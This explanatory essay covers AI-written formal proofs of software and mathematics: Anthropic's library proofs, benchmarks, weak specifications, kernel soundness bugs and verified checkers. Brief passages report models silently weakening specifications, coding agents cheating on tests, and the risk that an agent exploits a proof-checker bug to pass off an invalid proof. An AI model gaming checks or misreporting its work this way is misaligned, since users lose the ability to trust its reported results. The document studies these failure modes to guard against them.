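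In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the author writes the proof step by step. This takes more work, but it can handle arguments too difficult for a solver, such as those about the security of an encryption protocol. It also reduces the amount of software users must trust. A Dafny or Verus result depends on both the verifier and the solver, which are large programs. In the interview *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (Lorica, 2026), Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura points out that Lean is also large, but that only its kernel has to be right for a proof to be trustworthy. Users can also export a proof and run it through other checkers, two of which have been formally verified.

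### Proofs about 123 existing libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a joint project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. People wrote these libraries, so the project demonstrates a model's ability to write proofs, not the quality of its code.

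The libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests on open-source software. A fuzz test is a small program that passes arbitrary bytes to a library, and a tool called a fuzzer looks for crashes by running it on huge numbers of inputs. Claude's proofs cover 239 of these tests. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). A fuzzer could try only a tiny fraction of these inputs.

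*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site OpenNET, reports that the project converted the fuzz tests into formal specifications automatically, so nobody had to write one for each library. Claude then produced about 180 million lines of Rocq. A compiled program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

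Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. One, in the XML parser libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Others were logic errors. These bugs are useful evidence because developers can confirm and fix them without relying on the proofs.

The guarantee is much narrower than correctness, because a library can exit normally and still return the wrong answer. The faulty sorting function `sorted(set(xs))` never crashes on a list of numbers, so it would pass unless the fuzz test contained an assertion that compared its input and output. The proofs also don't cover parts of a library that the fuzz tests never run.

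The proofs also apply to versions of the libraries that few people use. Claude verified code compiled for RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor, and built into a single file with musl, a small C library. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load them alongside glibc, a much more complicated C library. The proofs' model of the computer also leaves out multithreading, loading libraries at run time, and hardware faults.

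### Proofs for common processors

Two projects soon produced proofs about programs that run on the kinds of processors in most computers and phones. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) presents what he believes is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an x86 Linux program built with glibc. The start-up code alone made this difficult. It compares strings, which takes 14 instructions in musl's RISC-V version but 316 in the version glibc selects for the team's processor.

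This proof covers a harder environment than the RISC-V proofs, but its guarantee has many conditions. It assumes one specific processor model and no outside interference. It shows that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way, but it does not rule out a crash during start-up.

In November 2026, *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) verified libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol behind the Signal messaging app. The proofs cover libsignal's unmodified code, compiled for ARM processors. Among other properties, they establish forward secrecy, which means someone who steals today's keys cannot read past messages, and post-compromise security, which means a conversation can become secure again after an attacker loses access.

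People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while other agents at Google DeepMind found the proofs on their own. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which nobody needs to read because the Lean kernel checks them. But people have to trust the specifications and descriptions of the processor that the proofs depend on, and these are about 26,000 lines, a lot of technical material to review.

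### When a model writes both the code and the proof

With lean-zip, AI agents wrote the program as well as its proof. It is an implementation in Lean of zlib, a widely used method of compressing data. Its main theorem is a round trip:

decompress(compress(d)) = d

In other words, compressing data d and then decompressing the result returns exactly d. The theorem is easy to judge because a reader doesn't need to understand how the compression works. But on its own, a round-trip theorem would also be true of a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, and it doesn't show that other programs can read the compressed files. It also doesn't cover the software that runs the program. For example, *who watches the watchers* describes how fuzzing lean-zip exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime.

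Proving that a program follows a published standard gives a different guarantee, which includes compatibility with other programs. In Anthropic's project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the zlib format. An agreed standard gives the prover a specification that others have already examined and used.

Often there is no such standard. The same project generated an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language. A Verus proof shows that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. Python's official definition is in ordinary English, so a proof cannot establish that the formal description is right. The researchers tested the description instead, by comparing the interpreter with CPython, the standard version of Python, on more than 1.7 million random programs. OpenNET reports that the results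 matched in 99.95% of cases. The researchers identified the remaining mismatches, roughly 850, as known edge cases.

### Proving a given specification and writing a new one

Benchmarks show that much depends on who writes the specification. VeruSAGE contains 849 tasks from verified systems written in Rust, including an operating system, a memory allocator and a storage system. Each task includes the specification and, where there is a program to verify, its code. The model must add the proof without changing the specification or the code, or assuming what it is meant to prove, and a separate tool checks for such cheating. Tasks average 947 lines, about half of them specification, and human proofs average 50 lines.

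The best combination of model and agent completed over 80% of the tasks, taking an average of 7.2 minutes per task. It is unlikely to have relied on memorised proofs, because it also completed 83% of the 157 tasks from the operating system Atmosphere, whose code was not yet public when the experiments began. Yang and colleagues had built an elaborate system that taught models how to verify programs, but Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 did better with a standard coding agent, a short prompt and access to Verus.

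VeriContest (Xie et al., 2026) includes a much more demanding task, in which the model gets a programming problem in English and has to write the specification, the code and the proof. On 687 problems from the practice site LeetCode, GPT-5.5 had the highest reported success rate, 5.51%. Claude Opus 4.7 achieved 1.88% with one attempt per problem.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) later reported that 7.79% of attempts on the same problems succeeded (535 of 6,870, with ten attempts per problem). They also used Opus 4.7, but divided the work among several agents that planned the program, wrote the specification and the code, and repaired failed proofs. They caution that the earlier scores were obtained with a different number of attempts, different opportunities for repair and different test software, so the figures don't show how much the agents helped.

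| Benchmark | What the model gets | What it has to write | Best published rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeruSAGE | Specification and any code | Proof | Over 80% |
| VeriContest (LeetCode problems) | Problem in English | Specification, code and proof | 7.79% |

The two benchmarks used different models and methods, so the missing specification may not explain the whole gap. Task size cannot explain it, because the VeruSAGE tasks are far larger than typical LeetCode problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those tested, so the rates are weak evidence of how the most recent models would perform.

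Proving a supplied specification is easier partly because a proof usually exists. Human experts had already completed the proofs in VeruSAGE, so every task had a solution. When a model writes the code, specification and proof itself, a failed proof could mean that the code is wrong, the specification is too strong, or the proof is missing a step. The verifier cannot identify which of these needs fixing.

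A model that writes the specification, the code and the proof also has more chances to make a mistake. If it got each right 80% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right only 51% of the time.

A third reason is that the verifier gives the model detailed feedback on its proof but can't check whether the specification matches a request in English. The model can also make its task easier by weakening the specification. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* warns that models sometimes do this without telling the user. The model can't weaken the specification when people supply it and a tool prevents changes to it.

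### Whether cheaper proofs change the economics

In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that formal verification has been rare because it cost more than the bugs it would prevent. His example is seL4, a verified operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C. As of 2009, its 200,000-line proof had taken 20 person-years, or about half a working day for each line of C. At that rate, a payment program of 1,000 lines would need 500 days of expert work. If a day costs $1,000, the proof would cost $500,000. A company that expected to lose $100,000 to bugs in the program would not pay that much, but it might pay for the proof if a model could produce it for $20,000.

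There is some evidence that proofs now take less time to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how Claude Code wrote a 7,800-line proof about one part of a compiler in around four days. A comparable proof had taken an expert several months by hand. According to Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof assistant, the researcher Ilya Sergey used Claude to produce a 39,000-line proof about the programming language Move in 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months, about four to five times as long.

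Both examples relied on experts. In the compiler case, the model adapted a proof technique that the expert had already published for a similar problem. In Sergey's case, Claude handled routine steps and repairs, while new proof strategies still required human insight. The examples show that models can save specialists a great deal of time, but they are weaker evidence that a programmer with no training in verification could get the same results.

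Kleppmann also thinks that AI increases the need for proofs, because people cannot carefully review all the code that models write. He would rather have a model prove its code correct than review the code by hand, and he considers proofs an ideal task for models because the checker rejects any invalid proof. De Moura and Lorica discuss a future in which engineers spend less time on code and more on specifications.

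The main objection is that most software has no agreed specification. The managers of an online shop might want software that will "recommend relevant products" and "treat refund requests fairly", but they may disagree about what these phrases mean and may change their minds next month. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't settle such questions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing specifications and choosing the right assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise.

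Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formally describe the code of one of the company's software toolkits, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a very good way to find bugs, but they don't think it settles whether the code is correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but adds that people mean many different things when they call software "formally verified".

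Kleppmann accepts that writing the specification will become the main challenge, but argues that this takes much less time than writing a proof by hand, so verification still takes less time overall. This argument is convincing where people already agree on what the software must do. The largest projects chose such cases. Nobody wants a library to crash, zlib has a published standard, and cryptographers had defined forward secrecy long before anyone verified libsignal. Kleppmann also notes that bugs often harm users rather than developers, in which case a developer may have little reason to pay even for a cheap proof.

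Software without a complete specification can still have a partial one. The online shop could prove that its code never refunds more than the original payment and never shows one customer another's orders, even if its managers never agree on what makes a recommendation relevant. The shop would still need tests and human judgement for everything those properties don't cover.

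## How code with a checked proof can still be wrong

When a proof checker accepts a proof, it establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. The program can still misbehave if the theorem requires too little of it, the proof leaves out part of the code, the software the proof relies on is faulty, or the physical machine behaves differently from its mathematical description. Someone who spends months writing a proof by hand is likely to notice some of these problems, but perhaps nobody will look that closely at a proof that a model produced overnight.

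### Contracts that require too little

The contract for the maximum function in the previous section had two parts: the result must be in the array, and no element may exceed it. Vempaty and colleagues describe a much weaker contract for the same task. In Dafny it could look like this:

```
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, m: int) {
  m >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)
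{
  m := 0;
}
```

Given [5, 3, 7], this function returns 0. Dafny correctly accepts it because the contract requires only that m is not negative. But a reader who saw the name `MaxCorrect` and saw that the function had passed verification could easily assume that it finds the maximum.

Some "verified" programs have no contract for their result. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for the 164 problems in HumanEval, with ten attempts per problem, using a method that Li and colleagues published in 2025. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those it accepted, 94.7% had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had checked things like whether the program would stop, but not whether its answer was right. Only 1.9% had a contract that referred to a definition in a separate specification.

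Vempaty and colleagues stress that the check behind the 1.9% figure is syntactic and only looks for a name. It would reject `ensures r == 2 * x`, a good contract for a function that doubles a number, and accept the `MaxCorrect` contract above. The 94.7% figure is more informative, because a program without an `ensures` line guarantees nothing about its result. The model followed the example in Li and colleagues' prompt, which lists expected results instead of a contract. Dafny assumes these results during verification and checks them only when the program runs.

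Most of the programs were fine. The main evidence is that 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's ordinary tests, and the verifier's approval adds little to that evidence.

Vempaty and colleagues' system requires every contract to refer to the specification, but 124 of its 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) for one set of Rust problems still failed hidden tests, as did 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) for LeetCode problems. Weak specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or errors in the tests could explain these failures. The study did not separate these causes.

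A more direct check is to turn the contract into a small program and run it on wrong answers. For the input [5, 3, 7], a good contract rejects the answer 0. Of the 1,316 verified LeetCode programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 also had a contract that passed this check and a similar one on its assumptions. The other programs may well be correct, but their proofs are weak evidence of it, and a later edit could break one of them and still pass verification.

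### Impossible assumptions and misread standards

A contract can also guarantee nothing because no input can meet its requirements. If a function requires an array with more than ten elements and fewer than five, its author can prove any claim about what it returns, since no array meets both conditions. Logicians call such claims vacuously true.

Tolmach and Klaus give an example from FaithformBench, which tests models that translate mathematics into Lean. The researchers gave one model the deliberately false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51". The right answer is 45, since 3^(x+2) is nine times 3^x. The model declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption is impossible and Lean can prove the false conclusion from it. All the specially trained translators in the test made silent changes of this kind, and the ones that were best at translating true statements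 made the most.

Misreading a standard produces a subtler error, because the specification looks sensible. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote in Ada/SPARK, a language with a built-in verifier. One program implemented FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme with several sizes. The program's encoding step packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The verifier accepted everything it had to check, and the program passed the standard's test cases for the smallest size. Only the test cases for the larger sizes exposed the fault.

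Published test cases are useful here because somebody other than the model worked out the answers. A second model is a less reliable reviewer. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications that models wrote for Verus. Some of the specifications accepted wrong outputs, others rejected correct ones, and language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the faults.

### Code that the proof leaves out

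A proof may be about a simplified model of the program instead of the program itself. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to formally describe Etcd, a widely used database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Etcd uses a published algorithm called Raft, and Claude returned roughly the description in the original Raft paper's appendix. That description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the code.

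One remedy is to produce the model with a fixed translation program, so that correcting a translation error once corrects it for every program. Another is to compare the model with the real program on random inputs, as Anthropic and Theorem did with their formal description of Python. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tests whether language models can fix real software faults and prove the fixes correct. It acknowledges that the link between the verified code and the patch that actually runs is not proved, and supports that link with similar evidence from test runs, fuzzing and attempts to break it.

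A proof about the real code may still cover only part of it. In April 2026 a Lean researcher fuzzed lean-zip, the compression program whose main theorem guarantees that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* on kirancodes.me, he first deleted the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent doing the fuzzing would not learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times.

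The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. That is a good result, though partly due to Lean, which prevents many such errors even in programs without proofs. The agent did find a crash in the unverified code that unpacks ZIP archives. A ZIP file states the size of its contents, and the program used that number without checking it. A 156-byte file could state a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The ordinary `unzip` tool first compares the stated size with the size of the file.

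Researchers had seen the same pattern years earlier in CompCert, a verified C compiler. A large fuzzing study published in 2011 found no bugs in its verified optimisation steps but found some in the unverified part that reads the source code.

### Faults in the trusted base

The agent's other discovery was a bug in Lean's runtime, the software that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. A 64-bit processor can only count to 2^64 − 1 before it starts again from zero, so when a malicious file set n to 2^64 − 1, the sum came out as 23. The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes, and the program could write far past the end of them. Attackers commonly use this kind of overflow to take over computers. The bug affected every version of Lean released up to that point.

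No theorem about lean-zip could have ruled out the overflow, because Lean proofs assume that the runtime works correctly. The runtime is part of the trusted base, along with the kernel, the compiler and the hardware, all of which must work correctly for what was proved about the code to hold when it runs.

Compiled code can also behave differently from its definition in the prover's logic. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Ilunga describes a Lean function that extracts a piece of a text. Given an absurdly distant position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, while the compiled version returned the whole original. Lean has an optional command, `native_decide`, that runs compiled code and accepts the result as proven. Using this command, Ilunga's team proved that the piece was both empty and not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction,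 so they could also "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

The kernel was not at fault, and Lean lists `native_decide` among a proof's assumptions, so a careful reader would have seen the warning. The Lean team closed the issue within five days. The mismatch matters for verified programs even if nobody uses `native_decide`, because a theorem about a program that calls this function describes the function's logical definition, but users run the compiled version.

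### A false disproof that two checkers accepted

Faults in the kernel are more serious, because the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with the help of AI. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language.

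*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the bug arose. Lean users can define a type of data by listing the ways to build its values. A definition is nested if the new type appears inside another one, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel converts nested definitions into a simpler form. If part of the definition did not affect the stored data, the conversion dropped it before the kernel had checked it. An invalid expression in that part could go undetected, and a proof could use it to derive a contradiction.

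Nanoda did check that spot, but an unrelated bug made it accept the expression hidden there. Its developer had fixed that bug about a week before anyone reported the one in Lean's kernel, but it was an older version that had accepted the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had read the report of nanoda's bug. The Lean team had a fix ready an hour after it received a minimal example.

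Lean's normal front end would have rejected the invalid definition, so it could reach the kernel only if someone bypassed the front end. Some people therefore proposed restricting the features that allow this bypass. De Moura disagrees. He argues that the kernel has to catch every invalid definition by itself, because an attacker could still write Lean's compiled files directly.

He concludes that checking proofs with a second program still works, provided both are up to date. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a different lesson in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), arguing that Lean's kernel does too much. In Isabelle and similar systems, the kernel contains only a few basic principles, and the developers derive recursive data types from them. The derivation is tedious, but a mistake in it cannot make a false theorem pass. Paulson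 also wrote that he knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the first missed.

Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system specialised in security to search Lean's kernel and had found several more mistakes, all of which nanoda caught. These cases came from a deliberate search, so they do not refute Paulson's observation about false proofs that people had published. His main point also stands, because a kernel that does less has fewer places for a bug. He admits that Isabelle has had bugs of this kind too.

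A bug in a proof checker is most dangerous if models look for one instead of writing a valid proof. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited, and coding agents do cheat on tests without being told to. An agent that found a bug in Lean's proof-checking kernel could easily use it to pass off any proof as finished.

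### Checkers with their own proofs

Breitner saw verified checkers as the real solution. In October 2026 Lean began to include one, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved correct under Breitner's close supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), also by de Moura, explains that everything con-leche accepts has a corresponding structure in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A contradiction has no such structure, so if set theory is consistent, con-leche cannot accept a proof of a contradiction and cannot have the hole that let the Collatz disproof through. It is also fast, checking all of Mathlib, Lean's library of 2.5 million lines of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

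Con-leche is still not wholly independent of Lean's official kernel, which checked the proof about it. It also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, where the faults described on the previous pages occurred. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same procedure. A false proof would now have to get past both checkers, and the same bug is unlikely to exist in both Lean's compiler and Rust's. A single command checks a proof with con-leche, con-ron, the official kernel and two other checkers.

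### Four questions about an AI-written proof

A month later, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof, which he had produced with Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean, an unusually large test for these tools. Nobody could read it all, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

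They followed a list of four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He wrote the list for anyone who hears that a theorem must be right because Lean has checked it, especially if an AI wrote the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four questions and applies them to 26 smaller proofs.

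| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Mathlib already contained the statement, and experts had examined it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Two separate tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical |
| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | Several other checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche and con-ron |

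The hardest question is often whether the formal statement means what it was intended to mean. Buzzard shows a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c and any n of at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert would spot this at once, but other statements depend on far more code. To understand what the company Axiom proved when it formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a reader has to check about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard has not met anyone who has done so carefully. In a recent release of mathematics by OpenAI, 290 results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

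A proof can be hard to compile in practice. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. An unusual axiom, such as the one that `native_decide` adds, would have appeared alongside those three.

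The community also guarded against malicious code. Compiling a Lean file can run programs contained in the file, and these might tamper with the checker, so the checkers read an exported copy of the proof that contained only data.

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the formal theorem is true, but an accompanying explanation in English may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give an example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. They asked ChatGPT to turn into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The statement is true, but the proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT's Lean proof used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted it even though the English proof was wrong.

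Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean version requires five. They claim only that the Lean code does not verify every step in the paper, not that the paper is wrong. Similarly, when a coding agent supplies a verified program with a fluent explanation of why it works, the proof may not support every step of the explanation.

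The first question is harder still for most software, which has no agreed specification to compare the formal statement with.

### Fetzer's objection

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification could not succeed even in principle. His article, *Program verification*, distinguishes an algorithm, which is an abstract object, from a program running on a computer, which is a physical process. We can prove things about an algorithm, as we can about triangles, but we can know what a machine will do only from experience and never with certainty, because a wire may break or a chip may be faulty. A proof therefore cannot guarantee how a program will perform.

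Fetzer's article provoked many angry letters. Barwise reviewed the dispute in 1989 in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. Some of Fetzer's critics replied that a physical logic gate behaves so much like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters, and that anyone who rejects mathematical models on these grounds must reject physics too. They saw verification as a science that makes very accurate predictions about programs. Two others, John Dobson and Brian Randell, agreed with Fetzer that nobody can prove a program will run correctly, but thought a proof is still good evidence because it rules out certain kinds of error.

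Barwise considers verification a branch of applied mathematics like any other. An engineer's theorem about a bridge is about a set of equations, and it applies to the bridge only as far as the equations fit. He warns against confusing the model with the thing it describes, but notes that models of computers are better than most because people designed the machines to behave in a known way.

This seems the right answer to Fetzer. His argument rules out certainty, but most users would settle for a computer that fails only when its hardware does. His argument is also a useful reminder that we need evidence to judge how well a model of the machine matches the machine itself. Lean's runtime overflow was a gap between the two, and so is the rounding that misleads verifiers of neural networks. Engineers found such gaps by testing and could then close them.

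### Proofs about the physical world

The gap is much wider when the theorem concerns the world outside the computer. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed building AI systems that come with a proof of safety in the physical world. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

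One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order, which would make a sequence only after receiving a proof that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had earlier made a bolder case for the same idea in *Provably Safe Systems*. They wanted drones, data centres and chip factories to require such proofs too, because even an AI far more intelligent than people cannot do what is provably impossible.

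Critics object that engineers have nothing like this today. For the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to check part of the landing computer's design against every permitted input. The check covered design errors in that component, but it could not prove that the rover would land safely, because a short circuit or a failed parachute would have ruined the landing even if the software were perfect. Despite enormous investment, nobody has proved that self-driving cars will not crash, because their sensors are noisy and nobody can list everything that might happen on a road.

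Proving that a new virus is harmless would be even harder, because it would take a reliable model of what the virus does in the human body over months or years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares asking for such a proof to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but does not consider it a substitute for other work on AI safety.

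Supporters concede that formal methods are little used, but they expect this to change as AI makes proofs and verified software easy to produce. They also argue that testing will not be enough against adversaries who are better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. The proposal allows for bounds on risk instead of absolute guarantees, so the world model can include its own uncertainty.

As the supporters predicted, proofs have become much easier to produce since 2024, but this does not resolve the critics' main objection. A faster prover does not help determine what an unfamiliar gene does, and if the world model accurately represents how little biologists know, the bound on the risk may be too loose to justify approving anything.

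The programme looks more practical when a computer controls the dangerous step. The DNA machine could run verified software that rejects any order without a valid digital signature from an approved laboratory. Proving that the software does this requires a model of the software and its processor, which engineers already have, but not a model of the human body. The signature check would not stop an approved laboratory from ordering something dangerous, or a thief from stealing the laboratory's signing key.
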